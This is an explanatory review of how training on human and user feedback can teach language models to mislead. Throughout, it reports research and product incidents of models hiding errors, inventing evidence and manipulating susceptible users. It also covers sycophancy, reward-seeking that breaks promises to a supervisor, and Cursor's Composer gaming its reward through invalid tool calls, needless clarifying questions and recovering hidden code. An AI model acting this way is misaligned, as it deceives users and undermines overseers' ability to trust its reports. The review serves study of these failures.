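| What the assistant does | True average value | Value to a trusting rater (h = 0.1) | Value to a suspicious rater (h = 0.8) |
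|---|---|---|---|
| Tries, and shows any error | 1 | 1 | 1 |
| Tries, and hides any error | 0.5 | 1.85 | 0.8 |
| Does not try | 0 | −0.3 | −2.4 |

Training favours hiding errors if the feedback comes from the trusting rater, and showing them if it comes from the suspicious one. The switch happens when h is two-thirds, so training still favours hiding errors when the rater thinks a silent log is as likely as not to hide a failure. Lang and colleagues ran a simulation with different values, and the assistant switched from hiding errors to showing them exactly where their theory predicted.

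Lang and colleagues use the term "deceptive inflation" for cases where the assistant earns higher ratings while making people overestimate it more. "Deceptive" describes the effect on the rater and doesn't require intention. A rater's suspicion can cause a different failure, overjustification, in which the assistant gives up real value so that people won't underestimate it. It might fill the log with details the rater would rather not read, to prove that an installation worked. Lang and colleagues compare this to a PhD student who spends a whole weekly meeting going over last week's work, leaving no time to plan the next steps.

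They also prove that, if training on partial information leads away from the truly best behaviour, at least one of these failures must appear. The proof starts from the fact that

apparent value − true value = overestimation − underestimation

The behaviour that training favours looks better to raters than the truly best behaviour, but is worse. The gap between how good it looks and how good it is must therefore be larger, so raters overestimate it more or underestimate it less. This theorem applies when what happened fully determines what the rater sees and training has unlimited comparisons to learn from.

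A rater who knew exactly how often the assistant hid errors, and who reasoned perfectly about logs that showed no errors, would judge its average value correctly. But raters base their expectations on earlier experience, and training changes the behaviour that those expectations describe.

### Working out what the rater believed

In *Modeling Human Beliefs about AI Behavior for Scalable Oversight*, Lang and Forré (2025) propose modelling what raters believe and interpreting their feedback accordingly. They illustrate this with an earlier experiment in which a simulated robot hand had to grasp a ball. Evaluators watching a video sometimes approved because they thought the hand had grasped the ball when the hand was only in front of it. Ordinary training treats that approval as a reward for putting the hand in front of the ball, but a system that accurately modelled the evaluators' beliefs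 could treat it as a reward for grasping.

Lang and colleagues compared two kinds of training on four versions of their software examples, using a simulated rater whose beliefs they knew exactly. Standard training produced the wrong behaviour in all four. Training that took the rater's beliefs into account produced the right behaviour in three, though the researchers attributed one of those successes to luck.

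Even a developer who knows everything a rater believes may be unable to infer the rater's values, because some feedback fits more than one set of values. For example, a successful installation produces the same log whether or not the assistant used the instruction that hides errors, so the developer can't tell from ratings of the log how much the rater would mind the instruction. When the feedback fits only one set of values, small mistakes about the rater's beliefs cause only small mistakes about their values.

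A developer would have to estimate what real raters believe happened. People don't assign a probability to every possible sequence of events on a computer, so Lang and Forré model them as judging a few broad features, such as whether the program works. This also covers raters who can see everything but can't understand it, like a person looking at a complete proof that is beyond them. Lang and Forré tentatively suggest using large AI models to represent raters' beliefs, but they have not tested this in an experiment. A more direct option is to pay for some ratings by people who have seen everything that happened.

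### Does ordinary RLHF teach models to mislead?

The theory shows that training can reward misleading answers, but not how often it does. In the best-known experiment on real people, Wen, Zhong and colleagues (2024, *Language Models Learn to Mislead Humans via RLHF*) asked participants to check a model's work from before and after RLHF. In a reading task, 35 evaluators had three minutes to decide which of two answers about a long passage was right, and could see the model's argument for one of them. In a programming task, ten students had ten minutes to judge whether a program was correct, and could run tests on it.

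The researchers trained the reading model once with a task-specific reward model and once with a general one built from Chatbot Arena votes. For programming, they had noticed that people mostly check code with a few simple tests, so they rewarded programs that passed the two easiest. RLHF made people approve the work more often but barely improved its correctness. The false-positive rate in the table is the share of wrong outputs that people accepted, measured on questions the model got wrong both before and after training.

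| Task and reward | Change in approval | False positives before RLHF | False positives after RLHF |
|---|---|---|---|
| Reading, reward model for the task | +6.0 points | 41.0% | 65.1% |
| Reading, general reward model | +9.4 points | 46.7% | 70.2% |
| Programming, two easy tests | +14.3 points | 29.6% | 47.9% |

This result is usually summarised as false positives rising by 24.1% and 18.3%. These figures are percentage points and refer to the first and last rows. After RLHF, the reading model was better at inventing evidence and at arguing consistently for a wrong answer. The programming model wrote more tangled code that still passed the evaluators' tests. When the researchers instead rewarded only correct answers and programs, correctness improved and false positives rose much less, which suggests that the flawed rewards caused most of the effect.

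*Is the evidence in 'Language Models Learn to Mislead Humans via RLHF' valid?*, by Chandna, Fluri and Carroll, examines the code and disputes that this was ordinary RLHF. During training, the software cut the passages so short that about 87% of them, by GPT-4o's estimate, no longer contained enough information to answer the question. The reward model didn't see the passage. The model under training usually couldn't find the right answer, and the reward model couldn't have recognised it, so a persuasive argument was almost the only way to score well. The software also cut off about a third of the programming problems.

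The critics then reran the reading task with the general reward model. They gave the whole passage to both the model being trained and the reward model, switched from Llama 2 to Llama 3.1, which could handle longer texts, and had it reason before answering. Accuracy rose from 49% to 72%, whereas in the original experiment it had stayed near 50%. In another run, they kept the newer model and prompts but shortened the passages again and hid them from the reward model. The trained model learned little, but its accuracy no longer fell as its reward rose. The missing text therefore accounts for most of the lost accuracy, but the original pattern of accuracy falling as reward rose also depended on the model or the prompts.

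Wen and colleagues replied that they had deliberately used flawed rewards. They meant a reward model without the passage to imitate people who can't check a long passage in a few minutes. They said that shortening texts is common in training software and that developers with less computing power may still have to do it. They also said they had never instructed the model to deceive anyone or directly rewarded it for doing so. In their view, the model misled real evaluators, who could see the passage, as an unintended result of training. The critics answer that these restrictions look more like bugs than choices because the paper doesn't mention them.

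Chandna and colleagues accept that optimising for human feedback creates an incentive to mislead, and that this has already happened in products trained on user feedback. They doubt that the experiment shows how strong the effect is in ordinary training on annotators' ratings. Their doubt is convincing for the reading task, since a competent developer would normally let the model see the text it is asked about. But more than a quarter of the answers were still wrong, and without human subjects they can't tell whether those answers had become more persuasive. They also didn't retrain the programming model, whose reward fairly closely resembled a hurried person's check. The experiment is best read as evidence of what happens when a model can learn to seem correct much more easily than it can learn to be correct.

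### Learning which users to mislead

In *On Targeted Manipulation and Deception when Optimizing LLMs for User Feedback* (2024), Williams, Carroll and colleagues trained language models on reactions from simulated users in settings such as emotional support and travel booking. The models reliably learned to manipulate or deceive users when doing so earned approval. For example, a model could please a user by saying that a booking had succeeded when it had failed.

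Models can learn to manipulate users even when only some are susceptible. When 2% of the simulated users responded well to manipulation, the models learned to recognise those users and manipulate them, while behaving properly with everyone else. This fits the covariance formula, which applies to each prompt separately. If susceptible users can be identified from what they write, manipulation can correlate with higher reward in their conversations and lower reward in all the others, so training can make it more common with those users and less common with everyone else.

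Average behaviour would hardly reveal the manipulation. If a model manipulated 90% of the 2% of users who are susceptible and nobody else, less than 2% of randomly sampled conversations would contain manipulation. Williams and colleagues tried adding safety training and using another language model to filter out bad conversations. These measures helped in some settings but backfired in others, sometimes by leaving subtler forms of manipulation.

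A language model simulated the users, and the researchers had built some of them to reward bad behaviour. The experiment shows that training can teach a model to find and exploit such people if they exist and are recognisable. It can't show how many real users would reward manipulation, or how strongly. Products that developers have tuned on real users' reactions provide some evidence on that.

### Models that side with the grader

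The behaviours so far are particular ways of pleasing a rater. A model could also learn a more general strategy of working out what its grader rewards and doing that. *Measuring Reward-Seeking via Contrastive Belief Updates* (Højmark, Scheurer and colleagues, 2026) calls this reward-seeking. The grader may be a reward model, a program that runs tests, or any other process that scores outputs.

Reward-seeking and reward hacking can occur separately. Meinke (2026), in *Alex Meinke's Shortform*, gives the example of a system that learned to spin a boat in circles in a video game because this scored points. The system was reward hacking but had no concept of a grader. A coding model that considers faking a test result, and decides against it only because a grader might notice, is reward-seeking but behaves as its developers intended.

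A model that tries to please its grader behaves just like an honest one as long as the grader rewards honesty. To tell the two apart, Højmark and colleagues gave two copies of a model opposite beliefs about the grader by training them on thousands of invented documents. One copy's documents might describe an OpenAI grader that prefers one style of code and users who prefer another, while the other copy's documents reversed these preferences. If each copy then writes in the style it associates with the grader, the model is putting the grader's preferences ahead of the users'. As a check, the researchers first tried the method on models deliberately trained to please users, OpenAI's leadership or the grader. The method correctly identified whom the model was trained to please in most cases, though it often missed the preference for users.

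They then applied it to four versions of OpenAI's o3, saved at different points in a training run that focused on capabilities and included no safety training. Across 14 sets of coding tasks, the later versions sided more strongly with the grader, whether the documents set it against users, OpenAI's leadership or EU law. The preferences changed much less when the documents set two of the other parties against each other, so the later versions weren't simply more obedient to everyone. The trend was clear on some sets of tasks and weak or uncertain on others.

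Another test made the model choose between honesty and finishing a task. The model had to promise a supervisor that it wouldn't use a certain editing tool, but it couldn't complete the work without that tool.

| Version of o3 | Broke the promise when it believed the grader rewards task completion | Broke the promise when it believed the grader rewards honesty |
|---|---|---|
| Early in training | 40% | 24% |
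| Late in training | 87% | 9% |

In each case, the documents also said that OpenAI's leadership wanted the opposite of what the grader rewarded. The late version was more honest than the early one when it believed that the grader rewarded honesty, and far less honest when it didn't. Even before reading any of the documents, it broke the promise about as often as the 87% in the table. If the model recognised that a test was measuring honesty, the results could make it look much more honest than it was.

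The o3 result is indirect evidence about human feedback, because this kind of training mostly rewards results that a program can check. If the habit of tracking a grader's preferences carried over to human feedback, a model would also track its raters' blind spots. Højmark and colleagues limit their claims to the coding tasks they tested, and say that a model might behave differently in ordinary chat.

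The effect may also not be general. vigji (2026), in *Does RLVR make Olmo a reward seeker?*, tried to replicate it while on a training course, using versions of the open model Olmo 3 from before and after a similar stage of training, but did not find it. One attempt on a different model doesn't refute the o3 result, but it suggests that such training needn't always produce reward-seekers.

### Why such traits spread

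Biologists have long used a rule called the Price equation to describe how traits spread in a population. It splits the change in a trait's average into two parts:

change in average trait = Cov(reproductive success, trait) / average success + change during inheritance

The first part is the same formula as the one for sycophancy, with answers in place of animals and e^(βr) in place of reproductive success. The second part accounts for offspring that differ from their parents. The equivalent in training is an update that changes how strongly the same answer shows the trait.

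*Trait Hitchhiking in LLM Post-Training* (2026) tests whether the equation works for patterns of activity inside a language model. The researchers trained a model on school maths problems and rewarded only correct answers. They measured the patterns at one layer of the network and let training change only later layers, which fixed the equation's inheritance part at zero. At first, some patterns were more common in correct answers, some were less common, and some were unrelated to correctness. The equation accurately accounted for how their averages changed over 20 training steps. A developer who grades every answer correctly can therefore still spread a trait that the grading doesn't measure.

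*Toward a Science of RL Dynamics* (Apollo Research, 3 December 2026), by Teun van der Weij and colleagues, extends this kind of analysis with a framework called Trait Selection Decomposition. The framework quantifies the pressures that make a trait more or less common during reinforcement learning, and the team tested it on several training set-ups. Arguments about whether training will produce reward-seekers have mostly been verbal, and the framework is meant to let researchers measure the pressures in dispute.

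*Physics of RL* uses a simple mathematical model to suggest that more varied training makes reward-seeking more likely. Suppose a developer has 1,000 training updates to spend. If they all involve the same kind of task, a trick that works only on that task gets 1,000 chances to grow stronger, as many as the general strategy of working out what the grader wants. If the updates are spread evenly across 100 kinds of task, each specialised trick gets ten chances and the general strategy still gets 1,000. The general strategy could then win even if it was very rare at the start. This is a hypothesis from a toy model. Developers often add variety to training so that a model can't rely on narrow tricks, and if the hypothesis is right, this could favour a model that has learned to work out what its grader wants.

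## What happened when deployed models were tuned on user reactions

Companies that tune their products on users' reactions have far more data than any laboratory experiment, but they change several things at once and publish only part of what they measure. Their accounts are good evidence of what went wrong but weaker evidence of what caused it.

### GPT-4o and the thumbs-up button

In April 2025, OpenAI released an update to GPT-4o that combined several changes, including better use of user feedback, memory and fresher data. Each had looked beneficial when tested separately. One change added a reward based on thumbs-up and thumbs-down clicks in ChatGPT. OpenAI believes that the changes together weakened its main reward signal, which had been limiting sycophancy.

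An invented example shows how changes that pass one at a time can fail together. Suppose that correcting a mistaken user earns 0.4 more reward than agreeing, and that each of three changes reduces this difference by 0.15. With any one change, correction still earns 0.25 more, so training still makes agreement rarer. With all three, agreement earns 0.05 more, so by the covariance result training makes it more common. A developer who tests each change separately and checks only whether agreement increased will approve all three.

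In *Sycophancy and the art of the model*, Lambert (2025) infers that OpenAI trained a separate reward model to predict clicks on individual answers, and that this model was too easy to over-optimise. He adds that reinforcement learning with several rewards will always increase the simplest one. "Always" seems too strong because the weight on each reward also matters, but a reward for pleasing people is probably easier to increase than one for being right.

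The new model flattered people, validated their doubts, fuelled anger, urged impulsive actions and reinforced negative emotions. Before the launch, OpenAI's standard tests had looked good and the small group of users in the A/B test seemed to like the model. Some expert testers said that its behaviour felt slightly off, but they were more concerned about tone and style, and none explicitly flagged sycophancy. No test in the launch process measured sycophancy, although staff had been discussing the risk for some time. OpenAI launched the model on the basis of the standard tests and the A/B test, despite the expert testers' doubts.

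The rollout finished on Friday 25 April. By Sunday, the company had concluded from early usage data, internal signals and user feedback that something was wrong. That night it changed the system prompt, the standing instructions a model receives before a conversation. On Monday it began restoring the previous version, which took about a day.

So users' reactions helped both to cause the problem and to reveal it. One likely reason is that a click rates a single answer, while people who used the model all weekend saw the same flattery repeatedly and could compare their experiences in public. They might not have objected to milder flattery.

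In its first statement, *Sycophancy in GPT‑4o*, OpenAI blamed too much focus on short-term feedback and promised to weight long-term satisfaction heavily. In a fuller account, it said behavioural problems could now block a launch even when A/B tests looked good. It also promised tests for sycophancy, more weight on hands-on testing, a voluntary early trial for users and announcements of even subtle updates. Weighting long-term satisfaction should help when people eventually discover that advice was bad, but it won't help when they never find out.

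OpenAI called its explanation an early assessment. It published no experiment that removed only the thumbs reward and no figure for how much more sycophantic the model had become. The A/B test doesn't show that people liked the flattery, because the update changed other things they may have liked. Lambert wonders whether the new version was a better assistant for most purposes and failed only at personal reflection and debate.

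### Composer and the silent programmer

In each round of training, Cursor collects billions of tokens (words or pieces of words) from live use of its coding model, Composer, and turns the programmers' reactions into rewards. It then tests the updated model for serious loss of quality, and can release a new version as often as every five hours. Cursor works this quickly so that the training data come from the current model or one very close to it, which lowers the risk of pushing a behaviour past the point where it helps.

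In an A/B test of Composer 1.5, the measure of edits that stayed in users' code rose by 2.28% and dissatisfied follow-ups fell by 3.13%. Jackson and colleagues give no sample size or margin of error, and don't say whether these changes are relative or in percentage points. Responses also became 10.3% faster, so people may have complained less partly because they waited less.

The model also learned two ways around the reward. The first involved tool calls, the formatted requests Composer writes to read a file or run a command. Cursor originally threw away training examples with invalid calls, so the model received no penalty for them. On tasks where it was likely to fail, a real attempt tended to bring a penalty. Training made those attempts less likely, so invalid calls became relatively more likely. Cursor fixed this by counting invalid calls as failures.

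The other, subtler route was to ask a clarifying question when an edit was risky. Composer learned to do this because part of the reward depended on the edits it made, and it could not lose reward for code it hadn't written. Good programmers often ask such questions too, but Cursor's reward never made yet another question worse than an attempt, as a sensible reward eventually would. The share of responses containing edits fell steeply until the company changed the formula.

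Jackson and colleagues accept that training on live use gives a model more to exploit, but argue that cheating is also harder to get away with. In a simulation, a model that cheats gets a higher score. Real users want their work done, so each attempted hack "essentially becomes a bug report".

Jackson and colleagues' own examples give this claim little support. Cursor caught the excessive clarifying questions through monitoring, and the paper doesn't say that a user spotted the broken tool calls. Jackson and colleagues also argue that if the reward truly captures what users want, raising it must improve the model. That is true by definition, but the two hacks show that Cursor's reward didn't fully capture what users wanted.

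Users will tend to catch hacks that get in their way. A model that keeps asking questions instead of working would surely have annoyed them eventually. They are much less likely to report a hack they can't see, such as a security flaw in a login page, code that hides its own errors, or tests written so that they can never fail. The programmer keeps the code and doesn't complain, so an insecure page gets the same reward as a secure one. Users also have no reason to report a hack they enjoy. If praising a programmer's plan leads to fewer dissatisfied messages, the reward goes up.

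Programmers can even misjudge effects on their own time. *Are Coding Agents Generating Over-Mocked Tests?* (2026) describes a 2025 experiment by Becker and colleagues in which 16 developers worked on 246 tasks. The developers estimated that Cursor made them 20% more productive, but tasks took 19% longer with it. The slowdown is out of date because today's models are far better, but a better model doesn't obviously close the gap between developers' estimates and the measured results.

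Cursor also used monitoring tools to find some later hacks. According to *Cursor's Composer 2.5 Brings Smarter, More Reliable AI Coding Agents*, one version of the model recovered the details of a deleted function from a leftover cache file, and in another case it decompiled a program to reconstruct code it was supposed to work out itself. Automatic tests scored these training tasks, so no user could object, though a user who only wanted working code might not have objected anyway.

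Longer tasks make it harder to learn from the final outcome. Cursor's *Composer 2.5* explains that one wrong tool call among hundreds hardly affects the reward for the whole job. The company therefore inserts a written hint where the mistake occurred, such as a list of available tools, and sees how the hint changes the model's probabilities. It then trains the model to match those probabilities without the hint, at that step only. This corrects mistakes that a satisfied user would never mention, but somebody at Cursor has to decide what counts as a mistake.

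### Where the goblins came from

A reward that did not come from users led OpenAI's models to use metaphors about goblins, gremlins and other creatures. ChatGPT offered a choice of personalities, and one of them, "Nerdy", had instructions to be playful and to enjoy the world's strangeness. OpenAI's *Where the goblins came from* (2026) reports that a reward used in training to encourage answers that fitted this personality also happened to favour the creature metaphors.

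After GPT-5.1 launched in November 2025, use of "goblin" in ChatGPT rose by 175% and use of "gremlin" by 52%. The Nerdy personality produced only 2.5% of responses but 66.7% of the goblins. Per response, that is about 78 times as many as the rest of ChatGPT:

(66.7 / 2.5) / (33.3 / 97.5) ≈ 78

To find the cause, OpenAI compared answers to the same task with and without the creature words. In 76.2% of the datasets examined, the Nerdy reward tended to give higher scores to the answers with creature words. The covariance result applies even though nobody intended to reward goblins.

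The habit also spread to training samples without the Nerdy instructions, where creature words increased by nearly the same proportion as in samples with them. For example, if the rate tripled from 1% to 3% with the instructions, it might go from 0.01% to 0.03% without them. OpenAI also reused some of the models' own outputs as examples for fine-tuning. An answer that mentioned a goblin could earn a high reward, enter the next set of examples and make the next model more likely to mention goblins. The company found many such examples in the fine-tuning data for GPT-5.5, along with mentions of raccoons, trolls, ogres and pigeons, though most mentions of frogs were legitimate.

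People noticed the goblin references before any standard test detected them. Users complained that GPT-5.1 was oddly overfamiliar, so OpenAI investigated its verbal tics, and a safety researcher who had seen the model mention goblins a few times asked for them to be included. Their frequency didn't seem alarming then. Users and staff noticed a bigger increase with GPT-5.4, and this time OpenAI traced it to the Nerdy personality.

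OpenAI retired the Nerdy personality in March 2026, removed the reward and filtered creature words out of training data. But GPT-5.5 had already started training, and it mentioned goblins more than GPT-5.4 had, even though it never offered the Nerdy personality. Staff testing it in Codex, OpenAI's coding tool, noticed this immediately, and the company added an instruction to suppress it.

The reward came from personality training, so the case is not evidence of what users reward. Users' choice of personality affected where the goblins appeared most, and their complaints helped to expose the problem. The evidence that the habit spread from one setting to the others is strong but indirect, because OpenAI does not describe retraining the same model without the Nerdy reward.

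The word "goblin" was also unusually easy to trace, because once someone suspected it, a program could count it in millions of answers. A slight tendency to leave out the other side of a quarrel could spread the same way, but it would be harder to trace because there is no single word to search for.

### How Claude's users rated conversations that could mislead them

Anthropic's data show what a developer would reward if it trained directly on users' clicks. In *Who's in Charge?*, Sharma, McCain and colleagues (2026) looked for conversations with Claude that could disempower a user in one of three ways. Claude might encourage false beliefs ("reality distortion"), make moral judgements on the user's behalf ("value judgement distortion"), or take over decisions that depend on the user's own values ("action distortion"). For example, it might take over a decision by writing all of a user's romantic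 messages and specifying how many hours to wait before sending each one.

A Claude model classified 1.5 million conversations from one week in December 2025. On a validation set, more than 95% of its ratings were within one severity level of a human's. About 1 in 1,300 conversations showed severe potential for reality distortion, 1 in 2,100 for value judgement distortion and 1 in 6,000 for action distortion. About 8% of conversations about relationships and lifestyle showed moderate or severe potential for at least one kind of distortion, compared with less than 1% of those about software.

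The ratings come from a different dataset of more than 500,000 conversations that users rated thumbs-up or thumbs-down between late 2024 and late 2025. The table compares the share of thumbs-up ratings with the average for all rated conversations. The last column covers conversations with signs that the distortion had happened, such as a user saying they regretted sending a message Claude had drafted.

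| Kind of distortion | Moderate or severe potential | Signs that it had happened |
|---|---|---|
| Reality | Above average | Above average |
| Value judgement | Above average | Below average |
| Action | Above average | Below average |

According to Anthropic, users like such exchanges in the moment but tend to rate them poorly once they seem to have acted on them. Reality distortion is the exception. People who had adopted a false belief, and in some cases ended relationships or confronted supposed conspirators because of it, still gave high ratings, and most showed no sign of regret. Waiting for the consequences before asking for a rating would therefore improve feedback on bad advice about what to do, but not necessarily on false beliefs.

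However, the study didn't follow the same people over time. The two columns describe different sets of conversations, and each rating applies to a whole conversation. The low ratings for value judgements and actions are also partly a product of the method, because the classifier often identified these cases by the user's expressions of regret. The high ratings for reality distortion are more informative, because a conversation can meet that definition whether or not the user is satisfied.

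A developer wouldn't normally train on raw clicks alone, so Sharma and colleagues also tested a preference model (another name for a reward model) that Anthropic had trained to favour helpful, honest and harmless answers. The researchers generated 3,600 conversations that invited a disempowering reply and kept the 360 most likely to get one. Claude Sonnet 4.5 wrote 32 answers for each conversation, and the preference model selected the one it scored highest.

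Using the preference model to choose the best of 32 answers barely changed the rate of disempowering answers. The preference model was therefore better than the clicks would suggest, but it offered no real protection. The prompts were artificial, and the model used for grading sometimes scored near-identical answers differently. The researchers also tested only selection and didn't train a new model on either signal.

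Disempowering potential became more common in the rated conversations over the year, with a sharp rise around June 2025. The data can't establish whether a feedback loop, in which approval produces more of what people approved, caused the increase. People may instead have had fewer basic failures to complain about. Suppose that 5 of every 100 rated conversations are disempowering and 50 are complaints about simple errors. If better models remove 25 of those complaints, the disempowering share rises from 5% to 6.7%, even though the disempowering conversations haven't changed. Users may also have grown more willing to discuss personal troubles. Anthropic adds that sycophancy has been falling from one generation of its models to the next.

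Anthropic announced no model changes as a result, but it acknowledged that its safeguards work mainly on single exchanges and could miss patterns that build up over many. It suggested studying users over longer periods. It also noted that people usually asked for these answers, with questions such as "am I wrong?", and seldom pushed back.

### Choosing the version that voters prefer

In *The Leaderboard Illusion*, Singh, Nan and colleagues (2025) found that Meta had tested 27 private model variants on the voting site Arena, then called Chatbot Arena, in the run-up to its Llama 4 release. They also found that a developer could publish the best variant and withdraw the rest.

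The highest scorer among many variants may have been lucky in the votes or may actually be better, and much of the dispute that followed was about which of these matters. Suppose ten variants all have a true score of 1,200, and the votes measure each with a typical error of 10 points. The highest scorer will get about 1,215 on average, but fresh votes will bring it back to about 1,200. If the votes are instead perfectly accurate and the true scores typically vary by 10 points around 1,200, the highest scorer will again get about 1,215, and fresh votes will not lower it.

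In a simulation, Singh and colleagues found large gains from testing many variants, but they report the size inconsistently, as about 100 points from ten variants in one place and about 50 from twenty in another. LMArena replies in *Our Response to 'The Leaderboard Illusion' Writeup* that these sizes depend on a spread between variants that the researchers chose. LMArena estimates the real boost from luck at around 11 points after 50 tests and 3,000 votes, and says it shrinks towards zero as new votes come in. On Arena's scale, an 11-point boost means winning about 51.6% of votes against an otherwise equal opponent.

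The researchers also tried it on the live site, entering two identical copies of one model. The copies scored 1,069 and 1,052, with four other models between them. LMArena correctly objects that the margins of error overlap, as one would expect with identical models, but a developer who can publish the higher score still benefits from the noise until more votes remove it. Two different versions of a larger model scored 1,097 and 1,059, with nine models between them, and their margins also overlap slightly.

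LMArena is probably right that the effect of luck fades. Selection for whatever voters like remains, and LMArena regards this as a benefit because the site helps developers find their best models. Those models are the best by the standards of LMArena's voters, on the questions these voters ask. In one released sample of 33,000 conversations, dozens of questions mentioned Star Trek and none mentioned Chaucer.

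Developers can also train on data from the site. Singh and colleagues fine-tuned a small model on three mixtures of data and tested each version on ArenaHard, a set of 500 difficult questions from Arena users. GPT-4o judged each version's answers against those of Llama 3.1 8B. MMLU is a multiple-choice test of general knowledge.

| Share of training data from Arena | Win rate on ArenaHard | MMLU score |
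|---|---|---|
| 0% | 23.5% | 66.5% |
| 30% | 42.7% | 64.4% |
| 70% | 49.9% | 65.9% |

Singh and colleagues see this as a sign of overfitting, meaning that the model improved on this test but not in general. LMArena answers that no human voted in the experiment. Another reason for caution is that a model could become much more useful in conversation without knowing more facts, and MMLU would not measure that improvement. The experiment does show that a developer with Arena's data can adapt a model to Arena's questions. In January 2025, 7.3% of Arena's prompts from December 2024 appeared again word for word.

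Several of the researchers had a stake in the ranking because they work at Cohere, which competes on the leaderboard. The team began investigating after noticing that the site was showing Cohere's model to few voters. The operators said every developer could test multiple variants, and they planned to state this explicitly. If a developer had tested more than ten variants at once, the operators would label the released model's score "provisional" until 2,000 new votes had come in. They did not adopt the proposal to publish every private score. Willison had criticised their first reply for not addressing this issue, since a developer who can hide the losing variants has an incentive to game the ranking.

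None of this reveals what Meta gained from its 27 variants, because the researchers could not see their final scores.

### The campaign to bring GPT-4o back

Users can also influence a developer by protesting. In August 2025 OpenAI made GPT-5 the default in ChatGPT and removed GPT-4o for most people. Within days it reversed the decision for paying users. After a backlash against the new model's colder manner, OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, admitted that the company had botched the launch (Roytburg, 2025, *Sam Altman admits OpenAI ‘totally screwed up’ its GPT-5 launch*). He also promised "plenty of notice" before any future removal (VentureBeat, *OpenAI brings GPT-4o back as a default for all paying ChatGPT users*).

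*Please, don't kill the only model that still feels human* (Lai, 2026) analysed 1,482 English posts with the hashtag #keep4o from nine days in August 2025. About 27% expressed attachment to GPT-4o as a companion, and about 13% described depending on it for work. Many people also objected to losing the choice of model, including one who wrote, "I don't care if your new model is smarter."

OpenAI restored GPT-4o, and when it later announced the model's final retirement from ChatGPT, it said that this feedback had "directly shaped" GPT-5.1 and GPT-5.2, with changes to personality, more help with creative ideas and settings for warmth and enthusiasm (OpenAI, 2026). OpenAI's *Model Release Notes* likewise describe GPT-5.3 Instant as reflecting users' feedback on tone, relevance and conversational flow.

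GPT-5.1 was also the model that users found oddly overfamiliar. OpenAI hasn't connected this complaint to the earlier one that GPT-5 was cold, so it's unclear whether the company overcorrected by making its models warmer. The two complaints may have come from quite different users. It would be hard to satisfy both groups with a single default personality, which is one argument for the settings.

The protesters were a small and unusual group. Lai's posts came from only 381 accounts, and people who post in public may exaggerate for effect. By January 2026 only 0.1% of users still chose GPT-4o each day, though at ChatGPT's size that is probably hundreds of thousands of people. OpenAI retired it from ChatGPT on 13 February, but the campaign continued. *The User Side of AI Model Lifecycles* (2026) sorts roughly 57,000 posts by theme, and about 30% of them concern either experiences with GPT-4o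 or trust in OpenAI. In October, supporters were asking OpenAI to publish the model's weights so that it could remain available without the company's support, according to *下架8个月，GPT-4o的拯救行动居然还在继续* (2026), a report by the Chinese technology outlet 量子位.

The protests began more than three months after OpenAI had withdrawn the sycophantic April update, and the qualities supporters praised in GPT-4o included its creativity and its reliability at work. Their loyalty therefore doesn't show that people want sycophancy, and their posts don't show whether GPT-4o was good for them. The posts do show that a few hundred vocal accounts can be part of a protest that changes a product for everyone, while people who were content with GPT-5 had little reason to post.

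## When both sides adapt: stability, drift and compounding error

A badly designed reward can make a model worse without any change in its users, and users can grow careless with a model that never changes. Errors compound when each side's errors increase the other's. In principle, a developer could test for this with three groups of users. The first would keep its habits while the developer retrained the model, the second would adapt to a frozen model, and in the third both the users and the model would change. If errors increased more in the third group than in the first two combined, they would be compounding.

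Other problems can look similar. Composer learned to ask needless questions because Cursor's reward was wrong from the start, and this would have happened even if users had never changed. Model collapse, the loss of quality in models trained on text from earlier models, can happen without anyone judging the text. A loop can also run within one session or one group of AI agents while the weights stay the same. *LLM Multi-Agent Systems Are Vulnerable to Herding and Runaway Cascades* (2026) describes an experiment in which language models' choices build up into recommendations that influence later choices. Such a loop affects the next version of a model only if the developer trains on the results.

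### A toy example over five rounds

This example uses invented numbers. An assistant handles some tasks that users can easily check and some that they can't. On both kinds, 10% of its answers leave out something important. On the easy-to-check tasks, users notice the omission, so a bad answer gets 0.5 less reward than a good one. On the hard-to-check tasks, they miss it, and the bad answer looks shorter and clearer, so it gets 0.5 more. The optimisation pressure, β, is 1, and each round of training starts from the previous round's model.

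By Shapira and colleagues' formula, each round multiplies the odds of a bad answer by e^gap, where the gap is the bad answer's reward minus the good one's. The odds start at 10 to 90, or 1/9, and the gaps add up:

odds after five rounds = 1/9 × e^(sum of the five gaps)

The gaps sum to −2.5 on the easy-to-check tasks, where the share of bad answers falls to 0.9%, and to 2.5 on the hard-to-check tasks, where the share rises to 57.5%. The last two columns of the table show the results for the hard-to-check tasks if users also change their habits.

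| Round | Easy to check | Hard to check, users' habits fixed | Hard to check, users check less each round | Hard to check, users check more as errors rise |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Start | 10% | 10% | 10% | 10% |
| 1 | 6.3% | 15.5% | 15.5% | 15.5% |
| 2 | 3.9% | 23.2% | 25.0% | 21.3% |
| 3 | 2.4% | 33.2% | 40.2% | 26.3% |
| 4 | 1.5% | 45.1% | 59.9% | 29.8% |
| 5 | 0.9% | 57.5% | 78.6% | 32.0% |

When users' habits are fixed, the model drifts a long way because it keeps learning from the same mistake. The error doesn't compound, though, because users make that mistake to the same degree every time.

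Now suppose users see good results on the easy-to-check tasks and so check the others less, which widens the gap by 0.1 a round, from 0.5 to 0.9. The share of bad answers reaches 78.6%, compared with 57.5% from training alone. If the developer had never retrained the model, less checking would have let more bad answers through, but the model would still have produced them only 10% of the time. The extra 21 percentage points therefore come from reduced checking and retraining compounding each other.

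The users' beliefs also become inaccurate. Someone who judged the assistant's hard-to-check work by its easy-to-check work would have been right at the start, when it was 90% reliable on both. After five rounds, the loop would have made the assistant's capability jagged, with 99% reliability on easy-to-check tasks and about 21% on hard-to-check ones. The same person would then expect it to be 99% reliable on both.

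A developer might not notice, because if 95 of every 100 requests are easy to check, the overall share of bad answers falls from 10% to 4.8% and the model appears to have improved greatly.

The share would grow much less if the developer started each round from the original model. A constant gap of 0.5 would then hold it at 15.5% however many rounds there were, and the growing gap would raise it to only 21.5% in the fifth round. Restarting helps less when the old model's outputs end up in the new model's training data, as they did with OpenAI's goblins.

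The last column assumes that users notice errors more as they become more common. Each percentage point above the original 10% lowers the gap by 0.02, so the gap reaches zero when 35% of answers are bad. The share of bad answers rises towards 35% and levels off. This is a balancing loop, but it settles at three and a half times the original error rate because users only check carefully while errors are frequent. If the share dropped to 20%, they would check less carefully and training would push it up again.

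### Stable points and when retraining reaches them

In *Performative Prediction*, Perdomo, Zrnic and colleagues (2020) give a general theory of such loops. They call a prediction performative when it influences the outcome it predicts. In their example, a bank charges a higher interest rate to someone it expects to default on a loan, and the higher rate makes default more likely.

Suppose that, for one group of borrowers,

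actual default rate = 5% + 0.5 × predicted default rate

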